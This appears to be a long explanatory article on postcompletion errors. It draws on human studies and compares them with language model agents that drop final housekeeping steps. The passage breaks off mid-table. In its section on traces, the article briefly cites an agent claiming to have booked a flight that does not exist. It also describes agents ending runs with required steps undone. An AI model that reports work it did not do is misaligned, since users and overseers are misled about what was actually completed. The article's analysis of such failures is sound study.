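# Why language model agents drop the final housekeeping steps of multi-step procedures

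## What a postcompletion error is, and how a language model agent works

A postcompletion error is the omission of a step that a procedure still requires after its main goal has been met. For example, a person takes cash from a machine but leaves the bank card behind, or collects the copies from a photocopier but leaves the original on the glass. Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, described the pattern in this way and used the bank card as their typical case. They observed that people make the error frequently, but not every time; the same person using the same machine usually takes the card.

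Most postcompletion errors do little harm. Ratwani and Trafton (2011), in *A Real-Time Eye Tracking System for Predicting and Preventing Postcompletion Errors*, mention a driver forgetting to put back the petrol cap, and an accident that killed nine people. In January 2005, a construction crew finished its track work for the day and forgot to return a mainline switch to its normal position, a step that was not part of the track work itself. A freight train carrying chlorine gas went down the wrong track and hit a standing train.

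A language model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands and using other software. Its tasks can also end with steps of this kind, such as deleting temporary files, restoring settings, writing log entries and notifying people, and it sometimes skips them. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a test of agents that work across several devices, describes runs in which the agent completed the main file or spreadsheet but never sent the required text message or wrote the required note. It is not obvious that this is the same error as forgetting the bank card, though the two look alike.

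### The definition and its four conditions

A *postcompletion step* is a required step that comes after the main goal of a procedure and does not help to reach it. In agent work the everyday name is a housekeeping step. A *postcompletion error* is leaving out a postcompletion step that one knows is required, after reaching the main goal. An omission counts as one only if four conditions hold:

1. The procedure required the step.
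2. The actor (a person or an agent) knew that it did.
3. The actor had already reached the main goal.
4. The actor still had a chance to do the step.

Experimenters exclude participants who seem not to meet the second condition. *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which people operated a simulated doughnut machine that needed cleaning after each order. The experimenters excluded two participants who skipped the cleaning on every trial, because an omission that never varies suggests that the person learned the procedure wrongly.

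The same experiment gave the fourth condition a clear cutoff, which is needed to tell a forgotten step from a late one. After each order, the participant had to turn to a second computer to collect the next one, and the cleaning counted as omitted if it had not happened by then.

Condition three depends on what one takes the main goal to be, and some published examples meet it less clearly than others. Ratwani and Trafton also count forgetting an e-mail attachment as a postcompletion error, but if the point of the e-mail was to deliver a file, leaving the file out means the task itself has failed. A workable test is to ask whether the person would still have what they came for if the step were skipped. Someone who leaves their card in a cash machine still has the cash, whereas forgetting the attachment leaves the recipient without the file. The text messages in *DevicesWorld* are ambiguous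 in the same way. A message announcing a finished spreadsheet is a notice, unless the user mainly wanted to tell a colleague something and the spreadsheet was only the means, in which case the message was the goal.

### Slips, mistakes and error rates

The condition about knowledge comes from an older distinction in the psychology of error. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend, and set aside errors in choosing a goal or deciding what to do. *Design rules based on analyses of human error* applies the idea to computer users, describing a slip as a case where the intention was proper but the results did not match it. A person who makes a slip therefore has the right knowledge but fails in execution, whereas a mistake starts earlier, with a plan based on wrong or missing knowledge.

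In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason uses two hospital cases to distinguish lapses from mistakes. A nurse who gives a dose of medication late has had a lapse, Reason's word for a failure of memory in carrying out a plan. A junior doctor who doesn't adjust a dose for a patient with kidney disease, not knowing that the disease requires it, has made a mistake. Li and colleagues classify postcompletion errors as slips or lapses rather than mistakes.

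From the outside, though, an omission looks the same whatever caused it. Reason lists four stages at which one can arise. A person may disregard the step while planning, forget the intention before the time comes, leave the act out of the sequence, or fail to notice its absence when checking progress. Norman adds that omissions are harder to detect than wrong actions, because someone who has neither performed the action nor remembered the intention has little to alert them to the error. An observer may also miss an omission unless it affects the result. If someone forgets to put water in the coffee maker, one of Norman's examples, they find out when no coffee appears. Skipping a postcompletion step produces no such sign, because by definition the main result doesn't depend on that step.

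How common are these errors? Reason had 95 people rate 15 possible omissions in photocopying, according to a summary that Tim Albert compiled for a health-care journal in 2002. Leaving the last original behind came out as the most common, as Reason had predicted from the characteristics of the step. Ratings are not counts, however, and even counts mislead unless one knows how often the step came due. The measure that matters is the *error rate per opportunity*:

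error rate per opportunity = times the step was left out ÷ times the step was due

In the first doughnut experiment, 31 people did 11 trials each, which gave them 341 opportunities to clean the machine. They failed to clean it on 56 of them, a rate of 16%. (Most trials included an interruption, so this is not a rate for undisturbed work.) The cleaning step was more error-prone per opportunity than the five steps that select a part of the machine, where the same people made 212 errors in 1,705 opportunities (five per trial), a rate of about 12%.

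### How an agent runs

A language model takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop; it answers one prompt and stops. An agent is a model run in a loop by software called the *harness*, which supplies the model with its text, carries out the actions the model requests, and applies the rule for when a run is over. Some developers reserve "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions, while others use "harness" for everything in the agent except the model.

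*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model can respond with a *tool call*, a structured request for an action such as listing the files in a folder. The harness then performs the action, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The run ends when the model sends the user an ordinary message instead of making a tool call. One run can contain hundreds of tool calls.

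All of this text has to fit into the *context window*, the maximum amount that the model can take in and produce in a single call. When the text grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version meant to preserve what matters, a procedure called compaction. Until then, the original instructions stay in the prompt word for word at every step. A person at a cash machine has no such text to consult, so any comparison between the two kinds of forgetting has to account for that difference.

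The *trace* is the step-by-step record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world after the run. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. Anyone looking for dropped steps needs the trace to see whether the agent tried to delete a file, and the outcome to see whether the file is gone.

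The harness, the program surrounding the model, keeps a run going as long as the model requests tools, so the model's output determines when the run ends. Anthropic gives the same stopping condition for its own agent loop, which ends when the model produces output with no tool calls. Hugging Face says the harness decides when a run is over, while GitHub's documentation for its Copilot agent calls the harness "purely mechanical" and names the model as the decision-maker. These accounts are compatible because the harness applies the stopping rule to the model's output.

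In a short example run in Anthropic's developer documentation, the agent edits a file and reruns the tests in its third turn, and all three pass. In the fourth, the model writes, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now," and the loop ends because the model hasn't called a tool. This basic rule doesn't include a check for remaining work. GitHub's signal for the end of the loop likewise means only that the agent has stopped and is ready for another message.

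Other agents end a run with an explicit command. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of desktop agents for blind users, the agent had to output "done". During one Excel task, it created a new sheet, failed to output "done", and went on creating extra sheets. *DevicesWorld* describes the opposite error, in which an agent issued its FINISH command after reporting that the required result did not exist. Ending the run is therefore a separate action from reaching the goal, and the model sometimes chooses the wrong moment for it.

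An exception occurs when a harness caps the number of turns. Under Anthropic's cap, a run that hits the limit stops with an error and no final message. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) sensibly concludes in its evaluation instructions that such a run has no intentional final stop to draw inferences from. In terms of the four conditions, the agent had lost its chance to do the step.

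### The database upgrade

Suppose an operator gives an agent the following procedure:

1. Copy the customer data to a temporary file, in case the upgrade fails.
2. Upgrade the database.
3. Confirm that the upgraded database works.
4. Delete the temporary copy.
5. Record the change in the log.

The main goal is an upgraded database that the agent has confirmed to work. The agent reaches this goal at step 3, when a test query returns the right answer. That answer is a *completion signal*, which is anything that shows an agent or a person that the main goal has been reached. Steps 4 and 5 are the postcompletion steps. If the agent skips them, the database runs just as well, but a file of customer data stays on the disk and the next engineer has no record of what changed.

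After the test result comes back, the run continues if the model produces a command to delete the file. If the model instead writes that the database is upgraded and working, which may be entirely true, the run ends, and steps 4 and 5 go undone unless the user notices and writes again.

The four conditions distinguish between possible versions of this failure. If the operator asked only for the upgrade, leaving the copy behind may be bad practice, but the procedure did not require the agent to delete it. Knowledge is harder to establish for a model than for a trained participant. At a minimum, the instruction must still have been in the context window when the step was due. The evidence is stronger if the agent had listed the deletion in its own plan, or if it reliably deletes the file in other runs of the same task. If compaction has removed the line about the log, the omission is closer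 to a mistake than a slip.

If the test query fails and the agent stops anyway, the failure is *premature termination*, which means ending a run while part of the main goal is still unmet. This can look like a dropped housekeeping step. In *Are We There Yet?*, an agent asked to save a Word document as a PDF chose the PDF format but never clicked the final Save button. That click was the last step, but it was part of the main goal because without it there was no PDF. Under the fourth condition, an agent that reaches a turn limit after step 3, or has no permission to delete files, does not count as having forgotten a step.

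These conditions also determine which runs count in the denominator of the error rate. If 60 of 100 runs reach a confirmed database with turns to spare, and the agent leaves the copy in place in 12 of those, the error rate per opportunity is 12 out of 60, or 20%. Dividing by all 100 runs would give 12%, but it would count the other 40 runs as successes even though the cleanup step never came due in them.

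Even a correct rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. Step 1, making the copy, is a fairly good one. Like the deletion, it is a precaution that takes a single command and adds nothing directly to the main goal, since the upgrade can succeed without it, but it comes first. If agents skip the copy as often as the deletion, they are careless about precautions in general, and the deletion's position after the goal doesn't explain why they skip it. The match isn't perfect, because deleting data is irreversible and an agent might hold back for that reason alone. The log entry doesn't have this complication.

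Saying that a job "felt finished" to an agent can only describe its behaviour, which is that the model wrote its closing message after a completion signal while required steps were still outstanding. Any claim beyond that would need evidence from inside the model, such as measurements of its internal activity.

There is little direct evidence on agents, and some of it conflicts with the analogy to people. It is unclear whether agents leave out postcompletion steps more often than comparable earlier steps. Even if they do, the causes may not be the same as in people.

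## Why people forget a last step they know

An explanation of postcompletion errors has to show why someone who knows a step remembers it on one occasion and forgets it on another. Most psychologists who have studied the error attribute it to memory, but they disagree about what goes wrong when the step is due. Some think reaching the main goal removes the support keeping the step in mind. Others think the step was only weakly linked to the rest of the procedure to begin with, and that any such step would be easy to forget wherever it came.

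### The Phaser game

Byrne and Bovair needed a task in which people would make the error often enough to study. They chose a computer game in which the player fires a weapon, the Phaser, at enemy ships. According to Li and colleagues, the player has to switch on the Tracker to fire and switch it off after destroying the ship. Switching it off is a postcompletion step because the player has already achieved the goal of destroying the ship. The player repeats the other steps until the ship is destroyed, and so gets less practice at switching off the Tracker than at the rest of the procedure.

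In an experiment with no extra demands, players forgot the Tracker on 13 of 140 opportunities (9.3%). Byrne and Bovair then had some players recall letters while they operated the Phaser. *Memory Processes of Sequential Action Selection* (Tamborello, Trafton and Altmann, 2015) describes this as a three-back task, in which the player keeps track of the letter three places back in a continuing series. Byrne and Bovair also measured each player's working memory capacity (roughly, how much someone can hold in mind while busy with something else) and split the players into high and low groups. High-capacity players without the heavy letter load forgot the Tracker about 15% of the time, compared with about 75% for low-capacity players with the load.

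Those two groups differ in both capacity and load, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of either one alone. High-capacity players with the letters and low-capacity players without them had error rates that did not differ significantly, and according to Ratwani and Trafton the letters made a difference only to the low-capacity players. A memory load seems to do the most harm to people with low capacity, but even high-capacity players with a low load forgot the Tracker about one time in seven.

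Byrne and Bovair explained these results with a computer model of memory. Each goal in the model has a level of *activation*, a number for how available the goal is at that moment, and a goal can lead to action only while its activation is above a threshold. Applied to the Phaser, the model works like this:

1. The player takes on the main goal of destroying the ship. This goal is highly active and passes activation down to its subgoals, which pass it on to the individual steps.
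2. The player carries out the steps for firing. The subgoal of switching off the Tracker is waiting its turn, and the main goal keeps it above the threshold.
3. The ship explodes. The main goal is now satisfied and stops passing activation down.
4. The subgoal of switching off the Tracker loses this supply. If it drops below the threshold before the player acts on it, the player moves on and the Tracker stays on.

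Earlier steps aren't affected because the main goal is still unmet when they come due. The letters matter because holding them uses part of the limited activation the model can maintain at once.

The limit on activation also creates a problem for the model. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, point out that the software Byrne and Bovair used keeps total activation constant, so one item in memory can lose activation only when another gains it. A satisfied goal therefore stays active, and interferes with unsatisfied ones, until something else takes its activation. This implies that people should make more errors as they have less to remember, which Altmann and Trafton call an awkward prediction. That prediction is also hard to reconcile with the 9.3% error rate when players had no letters to recall. Altmann and Trafton conclude that old goals must fade with time whether or not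 anything replaces them.

### Goals that fade and steps that cue each other

Altmann and Trafton wanted to explain how people return to a goal they have put aside, not postcompletion errors in particular. They tested their account on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs and constantly have to suspend one move to make room for another. Their main claim is that goals are ordinary memories, with no special store in the mind, and that the most active goal at each moment directs what the person does.

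They give the activation *m* of a goal by a simple formula:

m = ln(n / √T)

*n* is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, and *T* is the time since they first stored it. Activation increases with each retrieval but decreases as the goal gets older. Because of the square root, a goal four times as old needs twice as many retrievals to be equally active.

Suppose someone stores the intention to do a last step and five seconds later has to turn to something else for 75 seconds. If they don't think of the intention during that time, *T* grows sixteenfold, from 5 to 80, and *m* falls by ln 4, or about 1.4. This figure is rough because the formula assumes evenly spaced retrievals. Activation also fluctuates randomly from moment to moment, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 in Altmann and Trafton's simulation, so a fall of 1.4 is large. This randomness explains why a person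 can remember a step one day and forget it the next under the same conditions.

Rehearsing every goal thoroughly would not solve the problem, because old goals compete with new ones. In the simulation, a goal rehearsed for half a second faded several seconds before the next one arrived. Three seconds of rehearsal kept it available, but finished goals also stayed active and were more likely to intrude. The best compromise for the puzzle was about one to two seconds per goal.

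A faded goal can still come back if something reminds the person of it. Altmann and Trafton call this *priming*, in which a cue the person has learned to connect with a goal raises the goal's activation. The cue can be a thought or something in the world, such as the beep of a ticket machine as it returns the change. In a familiar procedure, each completed step cues the next. For someone who has filled up a car many times, putting the pump back brings the petrol cap to mind.

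Altmann and Trafton conclude that if goals fade on their own, people should make postcompletion errors by default, so a theory has to explain why they mostly avoid them. They propose that people learn a cue for the last step through repetition, or deliberately set one up. This is partly compatible with Byrne and Bovair's model, since an unmet main goal is itself a cue for the remaining steps. But in Altmann and Trafton's theory, the unmet main goal is one of several cues, and another can prompt the last step once the main goal is met.

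Practice builds these links, so we would expect more errors in tasks that have no practised sequence. *Post-completion errors in problem solving* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2005) reports that people make postcompletion errors when solving problems, not just when following a routine. This matters for the comparison with agents, which often have to work out the steps as they go.

Eye movements give some further support to the idea that people have forgotten the step. In 2008, Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton tracked where people looked between the second-last and last steps of a computer task. Looking at the button for the last step predicted odds of an error about 300 times lower, while each additional place a person's gaze had rested since the previous step predicted odds about 1.9 times as high. However, looking at the button may be a result of remembering the step as well as a cause.

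The evidence for fading itself is weaker. The time since the previous step was not a significant predictor once the model included the number of glances. Ratwani and Trafton suggest that the number of glances captures differences in how fast people's goals decay, but it could equally reflect distraction by other things on the screen.

### The doughnut machine

If each step cues the next, people should forget the last step most often when they are interrupted just before it. After an earlier interruption, they would still perform the step that cues the last one. Li and colleagues designed their doughnut-machine experiments to test this prediction.

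To fill an order, the participant worked through five compartments of the machine in a fixed sequence, from the dough port to the fryer. They had to switch on each compartment with its Selector button before entering any settings. The machine cleared the settings after each compartment, so nothing on the screen showed how far the person had got. After the fryer, the participant pressed a button to make the doughnuts and dismissed a report giving the number produced. The screen then returned to its starting state, and the only step left was to clean the machine. Meanwhile, a signal prompted the participant to turn to the second computer for the next order.

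The interruption was 75 seconds of mental arithmetic about packing doughnuts. It came just before the cleaning step on four of the eleven trials, earlier on four, and not at all on three. During training, participants had to correct any error before they could continue, so they probably knew that cleaning was required.

Li and colleagues compared missed cleanings with *sequence errors*, in which the participant went to the wrong compartment or stage of the procedure. In a second experiment, with different participants, participants had to clean the machine on only one trial in three. Those trials began with the message "There is some gunk in the machine, please clean it after this order." The table gives the average error rates from both experiments.

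| Interruption | Cleaning missed, experiment 1 | Sequence errors, experiment 1 | Cleaning missed, experiment 2 | Sequence errors, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the step | 29.8% | 22.6% | 41.2% | 48.5% |
| Earlier | 8.9% | 1.1% | 17.6% | 0% |
| None | 8.6% | 0.6% | 23.5% | 0.9% |

The prediction held. In the first experiment, an interruption just before cleaning more than tripled the rate of missed cleanings, while an earlier one made practically no difference. The second experiment showed the same pattern. (The earlier interruptions there came with a lower rate than no interruption at all, but the difference was not statistically reliable.)

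However, interruptions were just as harmful at other points in the procedure. In the first experiment, an interruption right before a step raised the rate of sequence errors by 22 percentage points and the rate of missed cleanings by 21. People who have lost their place seem about as likely to go wrong in the middle of the procedure as at the end.

When nothing interrupted them, participants in the first experiment missed the cleaning step on 8 of 93 opportunities but made only 8 sequence errors in 1,331. A theory of postcompletion errors has to explain this difference, and the interruption results don't settle why it occurs. Li and colleagues list several things that set the cleaning step apart: it comes after the main goal, it follows a completion signal (the report), and another task is already waiting. All of these were present on every trial where cleaning was due, so the experiments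 can't show which of them matters.

In the second experiment, participants missed the cleaning on 23.5% of the uninterrupted trials where it was due, compared with 8.6% in the first experiment. Li and colleagues attribute this to a weaker link between dismissing the report and cleaning, because participants practised the two together less often. But participants also had to remember from the start of each order whether it needed cleaning, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this made the task resemble a test of prospective memory. Participants also cleaned the machine on 45 of the 408 trials that didn't require it, and these unnecessary cleanings did not depend on where the interruption came. Some participants had probably lost track of which kind of order they were working on, which is a different failure from forgetting to clean.

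### Is it a separate kind of error?

Tamborello and colleagues argue that postcompletion errors can be explained without a separate mechanism. Their evidence comes from a task called UNRAVEL, in which 300 students made a series of two-way choices about a letter and a digit on a screen. Each letter in the word stands for one choice; U, for instance, means deciding whether a character is underlined or in italics. The students had to repeat the choices in order, with nothing on the screen to show which came next. A typing task occasionally interrupted them, for between 13 and 32 seconds on average.

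In their model, the current step sends activation to the next step and progressively less to each step after that. Occasionally a random fluctuation makes one of those later steps more active than the correct one, and the model skips ahead. Skips become more common after an interruption because the model has to rebuild its record of where it was and temporarily has less activation to send. The model's average error rates closely matched the students' (R² = 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match).

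UNRAVEL has no postcompletion step, so this result alone is not evidence about postcompletion errors. The argument depends on earlier work in which Tamborello and Trafton used the same model to reproduce those errors in other tasks. *A Generalized Process Model of Human Action Selection and Error* (Tamborello and Trafton, 2014), a short abstract, extends the model to skipped steps in a storytelling task. *Human Error as an Emergent Property of Action Selection and Task Place-Holding* reports that one model reproduced both the effect of interruptions on postcompletion errors and the combined effect of capacity and load in the Phaser game. Tamborello and colleagues conclude that a postcompletion error is an ordinary omission of a *functionally isolated* step, roughly one that the rest of the task does not depend on.

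This theory is simpler than one with a separate mechanism for last steps, and it fits the interruption results well. The fit doesn't prove that the errors have the same cause, though, because a flexible enough model can reproduce two patterns with different causes. The theory also leaves open why an isolated step has such weak support.

One explanation is that people remember a step better the more it contributes to their goal. Ament, in *The role of goal relevance in the occurrence of systematic slip errors*, taught people routine tasks in which some steps belonged to the task itself and others were there only because the device required them. People made more errors on the device's steps, took longer over them, and were more affected by a memory load when doing them. A larger share of their errors on these steps were omissions. If Ament is right, a postcompletion step is easy to forget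 because it contributes nothing to the goal, and its place at the end may matter less.

In the doughnut experiments, participants often forgot to press the first Selector, a result that Li and colleagues did not expect and leave largely unexplained. Pressing a Selector is a step that only the device requires. The error rate for the five Selector steps was about 12% overall, but it varied widely between them. In the first experiment, participants forgot the Selector for the first compartment on 115 of 341 opportunities (34%), compared with about 4% for the other four Selectors and 16% for the cleaning step. In the second experiment, they forgot the first Selector 33% of the time and the cleaning step 27% of the time.

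The step that people forgot most often in these experiments came near the beginning of the procedure, before they had made any doughnuts, so having already met the goal can't be the reason. Irrelevance to the goal can't be the whole reason either, because the other Selectors were equally irrelevant and people rarely missed them. Li and colleagues speculate that people have more to hold in mind at the start of an order, when all of its details still lie ahead. They mention follow-up work that tested three changes. Only giving participants arbitrary values to enter, which left them less to plan, significantly affected the error rate.

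There is still evidence that a step's position matters. Li and colleagues report that when Byrne and Davis rearranged the Phaser game in 2006 so that players had to do the last step before completing the task, the errors disappeared. The safest reading is that several things can make a step easier to forget, including coming after the main goal. This complicates the comparison between copying the customer data and deleting the copy in the database upgrade. If an agent skips both equally often, it could still be skipping the deletion because it comes after the main goal, and the copying because of something particular to the start of a task.

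### A network without goals

All of the models so far represent goals as separate items that can be more or less active. Botvinick and Plaut (2004) argue in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* that everyday action, including its errors, doesn't require such items. Their model of human action is the closest of these to a language model, because it is a neural network that learns from examples to produce the next action.

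The network's task was to make instant coffee or tea in a simple simulated kitchen. At each step, its input described the object it was looking at and the object it was holding, and its output was one action, such as picking something up, pouring, or looking at the spoon. The action changed the kitchen, which determined the next input. The network had 50 *hidden units* between its input and output, none of which represented "make coffee" or "add sugar". It was *recurrent*, meaning that the pattern of values across these units at one step fed into the next. This pattern was its only record of what it had already done.

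Botvinick and Plaut trained the network by showing it correct sequences and adjusting its connections whenever its choice of next action differed from the correct one. They went through the training set 20,000 times. Afterwards, the network made coffee and tea without error in all 300 test runs. When there was an instruction to make coffee or tea, it appeared only at the first step, so the network had to carry that information forward in its hidden pattern.

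They then added random noise to the hidden units to imitate distraction. With a little noise, the network made errors like those people report in diaries of absent-minded slips. It repeated a whole subtask, left one out, or did one that belonged to the other drink, such as adding cream to tea. Most errors came at the boundary between two subtasks.

They traced one of these errors in detail. After the network adds cream, its next action depends on whether the sugar is already in. The hidden patterns for the two situations are similar, so noise can push the pattern for "sugar already in" towards the pattern for "no sugar yet", and the network then adds sugar again. The network had often lost this information several steps earlier, while adding the cream, but the loss had no effect then because adding cream takes the same actions either way.

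This led to the prediction that distracting people in the middle of a subtask should cause more errors than distracting them at the end, even though the errors themselves come at the end. Botvinick and Plaut report that an experiment with people making coffee supported this prediction.

The doughnut experiments didn't test this prediction. Interruptions were most harmful immediately before the step, but they all came between subtasks or just before cleaning, never in the middle of a subtask. When Botvinick and Plaut added a single burst of noise near the end of a subtask, the network made no errors, whereas people interrupted between subtasks on the doughnut machine made many. This smaller conflict may arise because a burst of noise lasting one step is a poor substitute for an interruption of 75 seconds of arithmetic.

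The larger limitation is that neither drink involved a postcompletion step. Each sequence ended with drinking and then an action called "say-done", so the network never had to rinse the cup. The simulation therefore shows that omissions can arise without explicit goals, but not that postcompletion errors can.

Botvinick and Plaut retrained their network with different proportions of coffee and tea making. When tea was five times as common as coffee in training, the odds that the network would wrongly add cream to tea were 0.02. They rose to 0.07 when the two were equally common and to 0.15 when coffee was five times as common. Under noise, the network tended to slip into whatever it had done more often. If it had learned many sequences that ended after drinking and a few that continued with rinsing the cup, it would probably leave out the rinsing fairly often, though Botvinick and Plaut didn't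 test this.

Other researchers doubt that a network of this kind can explain human action at all. Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, defend the traditional view that goals play a causal part in behaviour, and compare the network with their own model, which has explicit goals. Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that the critique mistook superficial details of their simulation for fundamental parts of the theory. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* also objects that the training method is implausible as an account of human learning and that the network can't explain how people direct their actions towards goals.

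Some of the evidence against the network comes from how easily people change their habits. In two experiments, *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* found that people readily adapted a routine to new circumstances, and that their choice of action depended on more than how often steps had occurred together. It concludes in favour of explicit goals. Ruh, Cooper and Mareschal (2009), in *A connectionist approach to modelling the flexible control of routine activities*, took a middle course and built a recurrent network meant to work with deliberate control.

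Botvinick and Plaut's network received its instruction once, and its errors came from noise in its only record of the task. A language model agent's instructions normally stay in its prompt, so this kind of gradual loss is a less likely explanation for its omissions. The effect of training frequency doesn't depend on losing the instruction in this way, and could in principle occur even when the whole procedure is still in the agent's context window.

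## Remembering to act later, in people and in language models

An agent told to delete the temporary copy after upgrading the database has to wait until the upgrade is done. Psychologists study how people remember to carry out such intentions later without being asked again, which they call *prospective memory*. Gonen-Yaacovi and Burgess (2012), in *Prospective Memory*, contrast it with retrospective memory, where a question or instruction prompts a person to recall something they have learned.

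Researchers usually test prospective memory by giving people an *ongoing task* to keep them busy and a *cue*, the event or time at which they should do something else. For example, the ongoing task might be to press a key showing which of two numbers is larger, and the cue might be a pair of even numbers, which participants have been told to respond to differently. The task isn't interrupted when the cue appears, so participants have to notice the cue themselves.

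### Does holding an intention cost attention?

The psychologist Rebekah Smith argued in 2003 that noticing a cue always takes preparation. In her view, people who intend to act on a cue use some of their attention to watch for it, even when it is absent, which leaves less for the ongoing task. Smith asked people to decide whether strings of letters were real words, and also to press a special key when they saw any of six target words. McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues (2015), in *Dual pathways to prospective remembering*, report that intending to press the key slowed people's word decisions considerably, and that those who slowed down most were best at remembering to press it.

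McDaniel and Einstein accept that people sometimes watch for a cue in this way, but they think the cue can also bring the action to mind when the person isn't watching for it. In their *multiprocess* view, this can happen because forming an intention links the cue to the action in memory. It works best when the cue is *focal*, meaning that the ongoing task already directs attention to the cue's relevant feature.

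Einstein and colleagues tested this in 2005 with students who were sorting words into categories. Some had to respond to a particular word, such as "dormitory", which is a focal cue because sorting a word requires reading it for its meaning. Others had to respond to any word containing the syllable "tor", which is easy to overlook while thinking about meanings. The first group caught 93% of the cues and the second caught 61%. Sorting slowed down only in the second group.

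Later experiments tried to rule out the possibility that people were watching for the cue, which is hard to do. In one that McDaniel and colleagues describe, the cue appeared only once, after more than 500 word decisions, when people had mostly stopped watching for it. They still did well with a focal cue but very poorly with a non-focal one. In another, the experimenters told people to ignore the intention until a later phase, then showed them the cue before that phase. None of the 82 participants reported thinking about the intention before the first cue appeared, but about 40% did when asked shortly afterwards.

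These results fit the multiprocess view better than Smith's. *Loads and loads and loads* also cites studies in which adding an intention didn't slow the ongoing task, although Smith's theory predicts that it always should. When slowing does occur, it may have another explanation. Washington University in St. Louis' *A Brief Introduction* describes a theory in which people deliberately delay their responses to give themselves more time to notice a cue. But spontaneous retrieval also takes some mental resources. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* describes experiments in which generating random numbers disrupted it, whereas a moderately demanding second task did not.

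### When the cue is the end of the work

Most of this research uses cues that appear in the middle of an unrelated task. A postcompletion step, however, belongs to the same procedure as the main work, and its cue is the end of that work. The closest category in the prospective memory literature is the *activity-based* intention, which is an intention to do something after finishing another activity, such as calling a friend after dinner.

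It is unclear whether the end of a task is a good cue for remembering to act. The person doesn't have to interrupt their work to act, which should help. But the end may be marked only by the absence of further work, and that is also when people turn their attention to something else.

Brewer, Ball and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Divided attention interferes with fulfilling activity-based intentions*. They asked 120 students to make 210 word decisions and say "now" when they had finished. A screen reading "Thanks and Goodbye" marked the end, and the students then had ten seconds to say it. Some also had to produce a random number every 1.5 seconds, either until the word decisions ended or for a further 15 seconds.

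Of the students who did only the word decisions, 70% remembered to say "now". The share was 58% when the number task ended at the same time as the word decisions and 43% when it continued afterwards. With only 40 students in each group, the difference between 70% and 43% was the only statistically reliable one. Nobody said "now" late, which suggests that those who missed the moment had forgotten the intention rather than misunderstood the timing.

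In a second experiment, the number task again reduced success, from 82% to 53%. But among students who had first written down three times that they would say "now" whenever they finished the judgements, 91% succeeded even while producing numbers. This makes it unlikely that the students were simply too busy producing numbers to speak.

The number task, like the interruptions on the doughnut machine, seems to have done most harm when it occupied people at the moment the step was due. However, saying "now" was an arbitrary act, and each student had one chance to do it. In a familiar procedure, the preceding step can also prompt the last one, so people should forget a practised postcompletion step less often than these figures suggest.

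The comparison with an agent is limited in two ways. The students had to remember their instruction, whereas an agent normally still has its own in the prompt. The students also had ten seconds to act, but a typical agent's run ends with its closing message.

### Formatting instructions with a second task

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) is the study that most directly applies prospective memory to the end of a language model's work. Mittal took 90 prompts from IFEval, a collection of requests with formatting instructions that a program can check. There were six prompts for each of 15 types of instruction. One type required the reply to end with an exact phrase, while others prohibited commas or required a certain number of bullet points.

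Each original prompt contained a task, such as writing an essay. Mittal appended a second task, with a sentence asking the model to complete it as well. The added tasks ranged from a trivia question to five multi-step arithmetic problems, which Mittal assumed were roughly in order of increasing difficulty. In a separate condition, the added task was to summarise a news article. The table shows the percentage of replies that followed the formatting instruction.

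| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| News summary | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

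Every added task reduced compliance, and five arithmetic problems reduced it most, by 17 to 19 points. But DeepSeek and Llama both complied more often with three problems than with one.

The results for five problems are also less certain than they look. The pass rates correspond exactly to 36, 39 and 38 passes out of 54, but 90 prompts in each of three runs would give 270 replies per model, so this condition may have used only some of the prompts. If it did, a different mix of instructions could explain part of the drop. The drop for o4-mini was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and Mittal did not correct the tests for multiple comparisons.

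Mittal argues that models are especially weak at following instructions about the end of a reply, based on how compliance with different instruction types changed when one arithmetic problem was added. Compliance with "end with this phrase" fell by 17 points for o4-mini, 50 for DeepSeek and 17 for Llama. Compliance with "use no commas" fell by 11 points for DeepSeek and did not fall for the other two. Mittal's explanation is that a model can avoid commas as it writes each word, but has to delay the closing phrase until the rest of the reply is finished.

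The instruction to write everything in capitals is a counterexample in the same table. It also applies to every word, yet compliance fell by 17, 17 and 22 points, so for o4-mini and Llama it fared no better than the closing phrase. With six prompts per type and three runs, a drop of 17 points is three replies out of 18, which is too few to establish that instructions about the end of a reply are harder in general.

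### Did the models forget the ending?

The added task makes "the end" ambiguous, which is a more basic problem. In one prompt, the model had to write a rap song about Alexander the Great and finish it with "Peace!", with no words after that. The appended task was to summarise a news article. o4-mini wrote the song, ended it with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary. The program marked this as a failure because "Peace!" wasn't at the end of the whole reply, but the instruction was about the end of the song.

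Mittal's appendix shows that this was common. Mittal inspected all 187 cases in which a model did the added task correctly but broke a formatting instruction that it had followed without the added task. They fell into five groups:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model followed the instruction in the original task but dropped it in the added one | 55 |
| It kept the required structure for the original task and used another for the added one | 51 |
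| It wrote the required ending in the middle of the reply and then continued | 44 |
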